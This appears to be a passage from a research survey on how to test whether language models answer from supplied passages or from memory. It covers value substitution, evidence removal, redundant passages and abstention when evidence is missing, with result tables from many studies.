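People find these answers hard to classify too. Three annotators each judged 120 of Qwen2.5-14B's answers without seeing the automatic labels, and pairs of annotators agreed on 75% to 81% of them. A majority verdict existed for 116 answers and matched the automatic label on 82.8% of those (a kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In 18 of the 20 mismatches, the program had labeled the answer as following the passages, while the majority thought it came from memory. Fifteen of those 18 answers reported the false value and objected to it.

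The annotators were partly right, since the objection must come from the model's memory even if the reported value does not. But the answer tells readers what the document says and gives them a reason to doubt it, which is arguably the best available response. It deserves to be reported as a third category.

### A database that contradicts the world

Database values are often private, recent or hypothetical, so a model that answers from memory can be wrong even when its memory is accurate. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, tested this with a large football database covering players, clubs, countries, matches and transfers. They kept one version unchanged and made a second with false facts, such as different capitals, stadiums, citizenships and dates of birth.

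Editing a database is harder than editing a passage because one fact can appear in several columns and link several tables. Wang and Liu changed coupled fields together, so that a country's code changed with its name. They replaced each categorical value with a different real one, using each value once, and shifted numbers and dates slightly. They did not change the transfer and match records or the identifiers that join the tables. A program then computed the correct answer from each version of the database, so a question about a club's country had a definite answer in both.

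They wrote 214 pairs of matched questions at three levels. The first level needs one row of one table, the second requires the model to follow links between tables, and the third also requires it to find the relevant rows by sorting, counting or comparing dates. Each model received the necessary rows mixed with others, along with an instruction to use only the tables. GPT-4o marked the answers, including the accompanying short explanations. The table gives the percentage correct on the original database, then on the altered one.

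| Model | One table | Linked tables | Linked tables with reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4 / 100.0 | 94.9 / 88.6 | 94.6 / 89.2 | 95.8 / 92.1 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100.0 / 100.0 | 94.9 / 84.8 | 77.0 / 58.1 | 90.2 / 79.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4 / 96.7 | 89.9 / 69.6 | 66.2 / 55.4 | 84.1 / 72.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 96.7 / 98.4 | 92.4 / 72.2 | 59.5 / 44.6 | 82.2 / 70.1 |
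| Gemma-4-E2B-it | 91.8 / 86.9 | 74.7 / 43.0 | 45.9 / 33.8 | 69.6 / 52.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5 / 68.9 | 78.5 / 35.4 | 40.5 / 31.1 | 68.2 / 43.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 80.3 / 65.6 | 63.3 / 34.2 | 43.2 / 35.1 | 61.2 / 43.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 73.8 / 57.4 | 30.4 / 16.5 | 29.7 / 28.4 | 42.5 / 32.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 45.9 / 34.4 | 10.1 / 7.6 | 28.4 / 23.0 | 26.6 / 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.0 / 1.6 | 0.0 / 1.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 5.1 / 0.9 |

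The four strongest models had almost no trouble reading a false value from a single table, but they lost 6 to 20 points of accuracy when the question spanned linked tables. Wang and Liu conclude that models fall back on familiar facts as the reasoning gets harder. Their figures support this for the step from one table to several, but less clearly after that. GPT-5.4-Mini is the only model whose loss grew at both steps, from 0 to 10 to 19 points. For most of the others, the loss was largest at the middle level. Weak models had little accuracy to lose on the hardest questions, which also draw more on unaltered transfer and match records.

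The loss in accuracy may not come from memory. Wang and Liu read explanations for answers that had changed and found that many appealed to real-world knowledge, but they had not yet run a closed-book baseline or counted how many wrong answers matched the original database. Without that count, an accuracy gap can be mistaken for reliance on memory. For example, the models that Tighidet and colleagues tested lost accuracy on fictitious documents but rarely gave the real-world answer.

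In another experiment, closer to the football database's mix of real names and false facts, Tighidet and colleagues replaced a growing share of the names, dates and numbers in their documents with fictitious ones. Accuracy fell until about half were fictitious, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced. A mixture of real and invented details was apparently harder for models than a wholly invented document, which suggests that conflict with memory lowers accuracy somewhat even when the remembered answer never appears in the output.

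### When resisting is the right answer

The main objection to value substitution is that a model may be right to reject the new value. If a passage dates the first iPhone to 1967, a well-informed reader could consider the passage and still not believe it, yet might rely completely on one that gave a believable date. On this view, a model that gives the old value is showing good judgement about false evidence, and we learn little from its answer about how it treats true evidence.

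Abbas and colleagues largely accept this. They write that their test is better described as measuring "resistance to contradicting evidence". They consider the dates 2 to 5 years from the truth the closest thing to a fair test of where an answer came from.

Wu and colleagues found that one model can resist false documents more often than another and still use correct ones about as often. When the document was wrong and the model's own answer was right, Claude Opus kept its answer 58.5% of the time and GPT-4o did so 32.7% of the time. When the document was right and the model was wrong, they adopted the document's answer 90.1% and 90.3% of the time, respectively. Applying the old / (old + new) formula to the false documents gives about 65% for Claude Opus and 35% for GPT-4o. Reading those as rates of ignoring evidence would lead to the wrong conclusion that Claude Opus used documents much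 less than GPT-4o.

Resistance can equally come from indiscriminate distrust. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that a model that distrusts everything looks the same as one with good judgement until someone also tests it on information that is not misleading. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, therefore measured both sides. They asked seven models to judge factual claims, first without evidence and then with it. The persistence rate PR is how often a model keeps a correct verdict against false evidence, and the correction rate CR is how often true evidence fixes a wrong one. They combine the two as

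margin = CR + PR − 1

A model that ignored all evidence would score zero, with a PR of 1 and a CR of 0, and so would a model that always adopted the evidence, with a PR of 0 and a CR of 1. DeepSeek-v3 scored +0.235 and Llama3-8B scored −0.661, so false evidence misled the Llama model far more often than true evidence corrected it. Qwen3-32B gave the most correct verdicts of the three without evidence (88%), but still scored −0.115.

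The case against rewarding models for following the evidence they are given is strongest in medicine. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions that compare a treatment with an alternative, along with the clinical trials that experts had used to answer them. In both the questions and the trials, they replaced the treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. The models could answer that the outcome was higher, lower, no different or uncertain.

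The nine models were Gemini-2.5-flash, GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and 405B, Llama-4-Maverick, the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, which is trained for medicine. When given the trials, they mostly gave the same answers as for the real treatments. They accepted toxic substances about as readily as made-up words, although they had plenty of knowledge about the substances and none about the words. In one case, "ladder" replaced starting HIV treatment on the day of the test. Llama-3.1-8B reported that the ladder group did better, with 80% starting treatment against 72%.

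Mo and colleagues instructed the models to be sceptical, but this had little effect. With that instruction, the share of "uncertain" answers was, on average, less than 13 percentage points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones, for every model they looked at. They also had Gemini-2.5-flash flag dangerous or implausible evidence and passed its warnings to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which then expressed only slightly more uncertainty.

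A scoring rule that counts only whether the answer follows the evidence would give these responses high marks. That is fair in a narrow sense, because the question is what the given studies show, and the altered studies do report that the ladder group did better. Mo and colleagues do not claim that a model should always refuse to follow such evidence. But the responses don't warn the reader. A good answer about the ladder would report the studies' result and explain why it looks wrong, as Qwen2.5-14B's answer about *Jersey Shore* did for the date in the passages.

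The objection is a good reason not to infer that a model ignored the passage because it kept the original value, but it is a weaker defence of the answer when the task is to report what a document contains. If the record gives 1971 and the model answers 1964 without mentioning the record's date, the user is not told about a disagreement they may need to know about, even if 1964 is historically correct.

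### Values the model cannot know

One way around the objection is to use invented facts, for which the model has no remembered answer. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes a test that uses two copies of a document, identical except for one made-up value, such as a name or date. The researchers ask the same question about both copies. If the model answers with the value from whichever copy it was given, it must have got the answer from the document. The researchers built the test for a method that stores a document in a small add-on to the model instead of in its input, but the test works equally well for documents in the input.

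The two versions of the Orsley footbridge, with 1964 and 1971, work in the same way. Real material can too, such as a company's unpublished figures or events after a model's training ended. Sun and colleagues used 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025, having kept only claims that the models got wrong without evidence.

A model that follows such values may still answer from memory when the subject is familiar. Sun and colleagues found that models accepted new information more readily than they revised errors they were confident in. The two tests are most useful together. If a model follows unknown values but keeps a known date when the passage changes that date by three years, it can read the passage, and its memory is the most likely reason for the difference.

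A further test is to give a model a true document that contradicts its wrong answer, so that keeping the answer cannot be defended as good judgement. The six models that Wu and colleagues tested kept their own wrong answer only 4% to 7% of the time when the document gave the right one. The models that Sun and colleagues tested did much worse on errors they had repeated in every run without evidence. Accurate evidence corrected only 25% to 44% of those errors. The difference may lie partly in the tasks, since copying a dose from a document is easier than judging a claim against several pieces of evidence. Confidence seems to matter too, since DeepSeek-v3 corrected 67% of its errors when its verdict had varied between runs, but only 41% when it had been wrong every time.

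## Removing evidence to see what the answer depends on

The experimenter removes some or all of the evidence, asks the same question again and checks whether the answer stays the same. Unlike value substitution, this method works even if the evidence contains no value to change or the model would not accept a false one.

### Removing all the evidence

The simplest comparison uses the closed-book baseline. The evidence lift is

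lift = A(E) − A(∅)

where A(E) is a model's accuracy with the evidence and A(∅) is its accuracy on the same questions without any.

In *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026) tested ten models on questions about financial regulation in Mexico, such as deadlines and monetary thresholds. They used 98 questions for which a search had found text containing every necessary fact. The models answered 97% to 100% of these questions correctly with the text and 16% to 37% without it. The lift, or gain in accuracy from having the text, ranged from 63 percentage points for Kimi-K3 to 81 for gpt-oss-120b.

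If a model answers a question correctly with the text and wrongly without it, the correct answer very probably depended on the text. gpt-oss-120b did this on 79 questions and answered another 16 correctly both times. On those 16, it could have used the text, its memory or both. A large lift therefore shows that most answers in a set depend on the evidence, but it doesn't show where the rest came from.

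The closed-book prompt also allowed the models to abstain, while the other prompt required them always to answer. Hu and colleagues compared the two prompts on 56 further questions for which the search had found nothing. Eight models scored about the same under both, but Qwen3.8-27B gained 12.5 points and Claude Sonnet 5 gained 10.7 when required to answer. The difference in wording may explain some of the lift, but not most of it.

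The choice of questions matters more. The search had returned something for 135 questions, but an audit found that 35 of those results lacked some or all of the facts, and it set aside two more questions as faulty. Qwen3.6-27B scored 100% on the remaining questions and 86% on all 135. Without the audit, the failed searches would have made its lift look smaller. However, the AI agents that carried out the audit could see which questions models had got wrong, which may have made them more likely to call the evidence incomplete. The near-perfect scores may therefore be slightly too high.

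A model can have a small lift because it already knows many of the answers. In a separate closed-book test with a different setup, Claude Fable 5 answered 65 of the 98 questions correctly. From that baseline, a perfect score with the text would be a lift of only 34 points.

Comparing models built from the same base reduces this problem. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained three versions of a medical search agent from Qwen2.5-7B. The supervised version learned by imitating worked examples. The other two also went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The outcome-only version earned rewards for correct answers. The full version earned credit for a correct answer only if its citations supported every claim in its explanation.

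After training, they replaced the agents' search results with results for unrelated questions, or with a notice that the search had found nothing relevant. The table gives accuracy on medical questions.

| Version | Real results | Unrelated results | Notice of no results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 69.64% | 61.25% | 57.88% |
| Outcome-only | 74.56% | 69.38% | 67.75% |
| Full | 75.12% | 58.50% | 54.63% |

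The outcome-only and full versions were almost equally accurate with real results. When the results were unrelated, accuracy fell by 16.6 points for the full version and 5.2 for the outcome-only version. The exact drops are uncertain because Chen and colleagues describe the experiment as covering 800 questions drawn from four benchmarks, but the figures for real results match the averages over the whole benchmarks. The 11-point gap between the two versions with unrelated results does not depend on those figures.

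The experiment supports the claim that the outcome-only version's accuracy depends less on what it retrieves than the full version's does, which is weaker than their conclusion that it largely ignores what it retrieves. Outcome-only training may have made the model better at recalling medical facts. Or the full version may have withheld answers it could have given, since the prompt told the agents to point out insufficient evidence and the accuracy score gave no credit for doing so.

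### Removing one passage at a time

Removing all the passages cannot show which one mattered, so experimenters remove one and leave the others in place. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) compared three ways of editing a single passage. "Remove" deletes the passage, "replace" swaps it for one that does not support the answer, and "duplicate" adds a second copy.

They gave the models five passages per question, from two datasets whose questions usually require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They edited a passage the model reported using, preferring one also marked as support in the dataset. The table gives the share of correct answers.

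| Model and dataset | Original | Remove | Replace | Duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, HotpotQA (200 questions) | 58.5% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen-3 8B, 2WikiMultihopQA (100) | 54.0% | 39.0% | 37.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.2, HotpotQA (100) | 69.0% | 48.0% | 49.0% | 67.0% |

In a separate run on HotpotQA, Qwen-3 8B scored 58% with the passages and 22% with none. Taking away one well-chosen passage therefore removed most of the improvement the model got from having all five.

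Duplication left Qwen-3 8B's accuracy on HotpotQA unchanged but slightly altered which passages it listed as used. Jain and Vedam take this as evidence that an edit can affect a model's behavior without affecting whether its answer is correct. They found that removal altered the lists much more, but this is partly automatic because a model can no longer list a passage that has been removed.

Removal also shortens the input, but that was probably not the main cause of the damage, because replacement keeps the number of passages the same and did about as much damage. *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (2026) tests this more directly, using 64 questions that a model had earlier answered correctly with a certain passage and incorrectly without it. Deleting that passage again lowered accuracy by 77.6 points. For 59 of the questions, the researchers also deleted a different passage of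 similar length instead, and accuracy was 81.4 points higher than when they deleted the important one. This shows that shortening the input did not cause the errors. The figures do not show how often one passage matters this much, because the researchers selected questions with a large effect.

A deletion often leaves the answer unchanged. In *SELD*, Lei and Liu (2026) deleted a sentence that the dataset marked as support and, separately, another sentence of the same length. In 63% to 78% of such pairs, neither deletion changed the answer. On MuSiQue, models repeated 18% to 22% of their correct answers when the passages no longer contained enough evidence to support them.

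A finer measure looks at how confident the model is in its answer. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) defines the effect of removing passage s from context c as

drop(s) = (1/n) Σ [log p(yₜ | c, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log p(yₜ | c without s, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

where y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the original answer. The drop is positive if the answer becomes less likely without the passage. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* uses the largest drop for any one passage, and also the average of the two largest, because a claim can rest on several passages.

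When the answer stayed the same, this measure worked little better than chance in Lei and Liu's tests. Deleting the supporting sentence caused a larger drop than deleting the control sentence in only 53.9% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Their own method calculates 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the model's scores for every possible first token of the answer before and after the deletion. It picked out the supporting sentence in 82.7% of pairs. So evidence can influence a model without changing its answer, though that influence may be too weak to matter in practice, and measuring it requires access to the model's probabilities.

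### When two passages state the same fact

One reason an answer can survive a deletion is that the same fact appears elsewhere. Suppose the model receives two documents that both say the Orsley footbridge opened in 1964, and answers as follows:

| Documents supplied | Probability of answering "1964" | Loss from removal |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.98 | – |
| B only (A removed) | 0.98 | 0 |
| A only (B removed) | 0.98 | 0 |
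| None (both removed) | 0.02 | 0.96 |

When two documents each support the same answer, removing just one doesn't change the answer, so a test that removes one document at a time would give both a score of zero. The answer still depends almost entirely on having at least one of them.

The opposite happens when an answer depends on both documents. If A names the engineer who designed the bridge and B gives the engineer's year of birth, the model fails a question about that year when either is missing. Removing A, B or both might cause the same drop of 0.96, so adding the two single effects would count the same loss twice.

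Jain and Vedam tested Qwen-3 8B on 51 HotpotQA questions, removing one or both of a pair of supporting passages. Removing one passage lowered the average F1 score by 0.205, removing the other lowered it by 0.186, and removing both lowered it by 0.493.

However, the averages make the two passages seem to interact more often than they did. Removing both did more harm than the worse of the two single removals on only 19.6% of the questions, and the extra harm averaged 0.046. On most questions, one passage accounted for all the damage, but which passage it was varied, so the average harm from removing either one alone was low.

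On 13.7% of the questions, removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both did. In one example, the model could name the right series from either of two articles about the *Animorphs* books. Jain and Vedam call these passages complementary, but the pattern matches the one that redundancy produces in the footbridge example.

Long documents often repeat facts, such as a chart's figures in the text or a main finding in the summary. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) took 154 questions from a benchmark of long illustrated documents and looked for other copies of the facts needed to answer them. For 19.5% of the questions, a necessary fact also appeared somewhere that the benchmark had not marked as evidence. Claude did the search, and a check of 60 questions by two people suggested that it had missed some copies. Financial reports were especially repetitive,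 and in a larger sample there were copies for 14 of the 26 questions about them.

Yuan and colleagues then took questions that each model had answered correctly and covered up either the marked evidence or every copy of it they knew of.

| Model | Questions | Still correct with marked evidence covered | Still correct with all known copies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
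| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |

Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the answers persisted when only the marked evidence was removed but not when every known copy was removed. Removing only the marked evidence would therefore not have shown that these answers depended on the document. The answers that persisted after both removals could have come from memory, a guess, clues in the remaining text or a copy that nobody found.

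If the answer stays the same after one passage is removed, that shows only that the model could do without that passage. Removing every passage that states the fact shows whether the answer depends on it, but someone has to find those passages first. Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation, since five passages allow 31 removals and ten allow 1,023. When Yuan and colleagues covered the copies found by an automatic search, they got 78% of the extra effect of covering all the known copies.

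Even removing both documents cannot show that a model ignored them, because a model that remembers the date may still have read it in the documents when they were present. If both documents are changed to give a different date and the model answers with that date, it must have used at least one of them. Changing only one document can show which of the two the model follows, but it also makes the documents contradict each other, and the model may respond to the contradiction.

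### Removing whatever the model cites

Another way to deal with copies is to keep removing evidence until the model has none left to cite. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, do this for fact-checking, where a model reads a claim and a set of numbered sentences. It must say whether the sentences support the claim, refute it or do not contain enough information, and cite the sentences it relied on. Their method, Fact-Ablated Evaluation, then works as follows:

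1. Record the model's verdict and the sentences it cites.
2. Delete those sentences and ask again.
3. Repeat for four rounds of deletion.

If the model uses another copy of the evidence, the next round removes that copy too. A model that relies on the evidence sentences should eventually switch to "not enough information".

The main score, immediate sensitivity, is 1 − a₁/a₀, where a₀ is the accuracy before any deletion and a₁ is the accuracy after one round. Accuracy still means giving the original correct verdict, so lower accuracy is better after a deletion. The table shows accuracies calculated from the scores that Deng and colleagues report for FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia.

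| Model | All sentences | After one round | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 39.3% | 19.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 20.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct | 83.2% | 27.5% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.1% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama with standard fine-tuning | 96.2% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Llama with REAL | 95.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Gemini and Qwen had kept almost none of their original verdicts by the fourth round, so Deng and colleagues' conclusion that off-the-shelf models rely more on memory than on the evidence is too strong for those two models. Some verdicts survived the first round but not the later ones, which would be expected if other sentences also supported the claim or if the model had not cited everything it used. Memory is a more likely explanation for the claims, about a quarter of the total, on which Llama kept the correct verdict to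 the end.

Standard fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) made Llama more accurate, but deleting the evidence then hardly changed its answers. All the training examples included the evidence, so they did not teach the model when to answer "not enough information". It may have stopped giving that answer altogether, which would produce the same result even if it relied on memory no more than before.

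REAL, the training method that Deng and colleagues propose, shows the model each claim twice. With all the sentences present, the model learns to give the correct verdict and cite the evidence. With the supporting sentences deleted, it learns to answer "not enough information" and cite nothing. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

L = −log P(l*, E* | c, S) − log P(NEI, ∅ | c, S without E*)

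where c is the claim, S the sentences, E* the evidence, l* the correct verdict and NEI "not enough information". Redundancy would spoil the second half of this training, because a leftover copy would teach the model to deny evidence it still had. Three other models therefore search for supporting sentences that the dataset did not mark, and the method adds those that a majority of them find.

With REAL, accuracy on FEVER was almost as high as with standard fine-tuning, and the model gave up nearly every verdict after one round. It also scored 92% to 96% for sensitivity to deletions on three sets of scientific, climate and COVID-19 claims that it had not trained on. On the climate claims, however, its accuracy with all the sentences present was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after standard fine-tuning. It may have learned to answer "not enough information" too readily when the evidence is scattered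 across several sources.

The near-perfect scores are also less surprising than they look, because REAL trains on almost exactly the change that the test makes. They show that the model can detect when supporting sentences are missing, but not that it would change its verdict correctly if those sentences had different content.

### Removing everything except the evidence

When a model answers wrongly despite having the evidence, it may have failed to find the relevant passage in a long text, or found it and failed to use it. Removing the irrelevant text helps distinguish these two failures. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) compares four matched conditions: no evidence, the full text, a few passages chosen by a search program, and only the passages marked as evidence.

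If a model does badly even with the marked passages alone, searching through a long text cannot be the problem. If it does well with the marked passages but badly with the full text, it can use the evidence but has trouble finding it. If it does worse with the search results than with the full text, the search probably missed something.

Xia measures how much of the possible benefit a condition c provides with the ratio

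R = (S_c − S_none) / (S_marked − S_none)

where S is the average score in each condition. The denominator is the evidence lift with the marked passages alone, so the ratio adjusts for how much the model knew already. The table gives F1 scores for 200 artificial questions with made-up facts and 200 from HotpotQA.

| Model and questions | No evidence | Full text | Search results | Marked passages |
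|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, artificial | 0.000 | 0.538 | 0.975 | 0.903 |
| Qwen3-14B, artificial | 0.008 | 0.526 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Gemma3-12B, artificial | 0.000 | 0.514 | 0.845 | 0.990 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HotpotQA | 0.241 | 0.733 | 0.590 | 0.767 |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 0.301 | 0.689 | 0.558 | 0.795 |
| Gemma3-12B, HotpotQA | 0.291 | 0.668 | 0.561 | 0.791 |

For Qwen2.5-14B on HotpotQA, the full text gives a ratio of (0.733 − 0.241) / (0.767 − 0.241), or 0.94, and the search results give 0.66. Xia averages over groups of similar questions and gets 0.91 and 0.64. The model used most of the evidence when it had the full text, and the search seems to have left out passages the model needed. On the artificial questions, the models did well with short inputs but lost about half the benefit when given the full text, which suggests that they had trouble finding the evidence in it.

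The ratio is meaningless if the marked passages do not improve the score. This happened in 9 or 10 of the 38 groups of HotpotQA questions. All of these groups contained questions that compare two things, which the models already answered well without evidence. The ratio can also exceed 1, because the marked passages may leave out helpful context. It does so for Qwen2.5-14B with search results on the artificial questions.

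In a larger set of artificial questions, Xia varied the length of the full text. The ratio for Qwen2.5-14B fell from 0.999 at 4,000 tokens to 0.599 at 8,000, 0.301 at 16,000 and 0.163 at 32,000. The other two models ended up almost equally low. At the longest setting, all three did best when the evidence was in the last tenth of the text. With search results, the ratio hardly changed.

From 8,000 tokens upward, the ratio in these figures roughly halves each time the length doubles, so their product is always about 5,000. The same pattern would appear if the software gave each model only the last 5,000 tokens or so and discarded the rest. Xia set the software to accept 32,768 tokens and treated truncation as a risk only near that limit, so this explanation is possible but not established. Recording how many tokens each model processed would show whether it failed to find the evidence or never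 received it.

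## Testing whether models abstain when the evidence is absent

Once an experimenter has removed everything that settles a question, the correct response is to abstain. Writing the answer key still takes care, because people use "absence of evidence" for two situations that call for different replies. Somebody may have looked for something and recorded that it was not there, or the record may not mention it at all.

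### A record of absence and the absence of a record

Suppose a model receives a patient's notes, an instruction to answer only from them, and the question "Did the patient have a blood clot in the left leg on 4 March?" The notes come in different versions, which all begin "4 March. Left calf swollen since yesterday." and differ only in the next sentence.

| Next sentence | Kind of evidence | Correct response |
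|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound of the left leg, thigh to ankle: clot in a calf vein. | Positive observation | Yes |
| Ultrasound of the left leg, thigh to ankle: no clot. | Record of absence | No |
| Ultrasound of the gallbladder: no stones. | No record | Cannot be determined |
| Ultrasound of the left thigh: no clot. | Incomplete record of absence | Cannot be determined |

In the second version, a scan of the whole leg found no clot, so the notes support "no", at least if the scan is reliable. In the third, the notes don't show that anyone looked for a clot. The patient may have had one that nobody scanned for, or the result may be in another file, so "no" has as little support as "yes". The fourth version is like the second, except that the scan did not include the swollen calf.

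Some clinical systems distinguish a stated "no" from missing information. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) has a model label each fact in a hospital discharge summary as "yes", "no" or "not documented". "Patient denies alcohol use" counts as a "no" for substance use, while no mention of substance use counts as "not documented". "No family history of cognitive impairment" doesn't count as a "no" for the patient, because it describes the patient's relatives.

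Without such rules, models may treat missing information as a sign that nothing is wrong. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that a model recognised that it could not yet decide 5.2% of the time when patients' histories were complete, and only 13.8% of the time when they were 20% complete.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give a general rule. S(q) is the scope of the question and S(E) is the scope that the evidence describes. If the evidence contains no positive observation, "no" is correct only when the evidence covers S(E) completely and

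S(q) ⊆ S(E)

Otherwise the answer is unknown. In the example, S(q) is the veins of the left leg, and the thigh scan covers only some of them. The rule also applies to lists. If a complete index of a conference's titles lacks a certain phrase, no paper at that conference has the phrase in its title. The first 20 results of a keyword search are not enough to show this, and neither is a complete index of the main track alone.

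Min and colleagues wrote 2,500 pairs of items to test models on the rule. The two items in a pair have the same question and list the same facts. They differ only in coverage, so one supports "no" and the other supports only "unknown". A model that always gave the same answer would fail every pair.

| Model | Said "no" when coverage was incomplete or too narrow | Said "unknown" when coverage was complete | Both members right | Both right with the rule stated and step-by-step reasoning |
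|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 21.6% | 42.8% | 68.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 11.8% | 47.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 0.9% | 23.2% | 70.9% |

Under the plain prompt, all three models said "no" too readily. They did worst when they had to infer the coverage from the type of source. Depending on the model and prompt, they answered correctly for 82% to 100% of the complete sources in these pairs but only 0% to 28% of the partial ones. Some of those labels may be debatable, since a program assigned them and people inspected only a sample.

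The problem also appeared with real documents, though less uniformly. Given one subsection of a drug label's warnings, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly replied "unknown" 41% of the time under the plain prompt. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, it did so every time and also recognised every full warnings section as complete. But with the same prompt, it replied "unknown" to only 28% of incomplete lists of conference papers.

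These pairs leave out the positive observation. Other studies pair a positive observation with strict absence but leave out the record of absence. For instance, *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) pairs solvable language puzzles with unsolvable versions made by deleting one example. Including all three kinds in one item would catch more mistakes. A model that treats silence as "no" would fail on the gallbladder note, and one that abstains whenever it finds no clot would fail on the full leg scan. A model that guesses "yes" because the calf is swollen would fail on both.

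### Five kinds of missing evidence

Missing evidence is easier to notice in some cases than in others. The table lists five cases, roughly from easiest to hardest, for the question "In what year was the designer of the Orsley footbridge born?"

| What the model receives | Example | What could prompt an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Empty context | Nothing | Memory or a guess |
| Off-topic passages | The Pell Street library lends books and maps. | Memory or a guess, although the passages are plainly irrelevant |
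| On-topic passages without the answer | The Orsley footbridge opened in 1964. | A year that belongs to something else |
| All but one link of a chain | Edith Marlow designed the Orsley footbridge. She opened her office in 1950. | The right person and a year connected with her |
| A passage altered to mislead | Edith Marlow, born in 1931, designed the Orsley footbridge. (The original gave 1922.) | A complete but false answer |

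The order in the table reflects how closely the material resembles an answer, but it has exceptions. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) asked 1,500 questions about facts that patients' records did not state. Claude Haiku answered every question when it had no record, but abstained on 90.7% when it had the full record. Abstention also rose from 20.4% to 74.7% for Claude Sonnet and from 35.5% to 70.1% for DeepSeek, while GPT-4o-mini stayed near 70%. Having no record was therefore harder for three of the four models, perhaps because they had nothing to check the question against. When the models were given records, longer records led to more unsupported answers than the last visit alone, which fits the order in the table.

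Unlike the others, the altered passage contains an answer, so it does not meet the standard of strict evidence absence. A test of value substitution would count "1931" as correct. Abstaining is better only if there is reason to distrust the passage, such as a conflict with the model's memory or another document.

### Early tests and lucky right answers

Unanswerable questions became a standard part of reading tests with SQuAD 2.0. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced the dataset because earlier ones either had only answerable questions or included computer-generated unanswerable ones that were easy to spot. For SQuAD 2.0, crowdworkers wrote over 50,000 questions that looked answerable from a paragraph but were not. A strong system of the time scored 86% F1 on the original SQuAD and 66% on SQuAD 2.0.

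Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, applied the idea to retrieved passages. They call a context sufficient if it gives a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. A reader may combine facts from the context but may not supply missing connections. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if another sentence mentions a train from Paris to Marseille, which places Paris in France.

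Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had matched human labels on 93% of 115 test items, labelled each context as sufficient or insufficient for answering the question. It labelled 55.4% of the contexts in MuSiQue insufficient. The models under test, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, often answered wrongly instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient. They also abstained less overall when given passages. Gemini's abstention rate fell from 100% without passages to 18.6% with them, and Claude's fell from 84.1% to 52%. Some of this fall was appropriate, since many of the passages did contain the answer.

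The models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues think most of these answers came from memory, but found other causes too. A model has an even chance of guessing a yes-or-no answer correctly, and a partial passage can supply the one fact the model did not already know. Some contexts were also mislabeled as insufficient.

Joren and colleagues want a model to combine the passages with information from its memory, so they don't count a correct answer from memory as a failure. When the model is told to use only the evidence, such an answer should count as a failure, because answering from memory will produce a false answer whenever the memory is wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) counts every answer as a failure when the model should abstain, and reports the correct ones separately. Reporting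 them separately is useful because a true but unsupported answer usually does less harm than a false one.

### Checking that no answer can be inferred

The causes of lucky answers also show why insufficient context is a weaker standard than strict absence. A context can be insufficient and still narrow the choice to two names. A strict item needs the same search for leaks and blind check as any other, and the blind checkers should also try to reach an answer by elimination. Two further checks help:

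1. Check whether the record claims to be complete. If it does, the correct response may be "no".
2. Force a model to guess, once with the remaining evidence and once with none. If it does better with the evidence, something in there still points to the answer.

Forcing the model to guess works best with invented facts. If the facts are real, a passage may trigger recall of something the model learned in training, which would raise its score even if the passage contained no clue to the answer.

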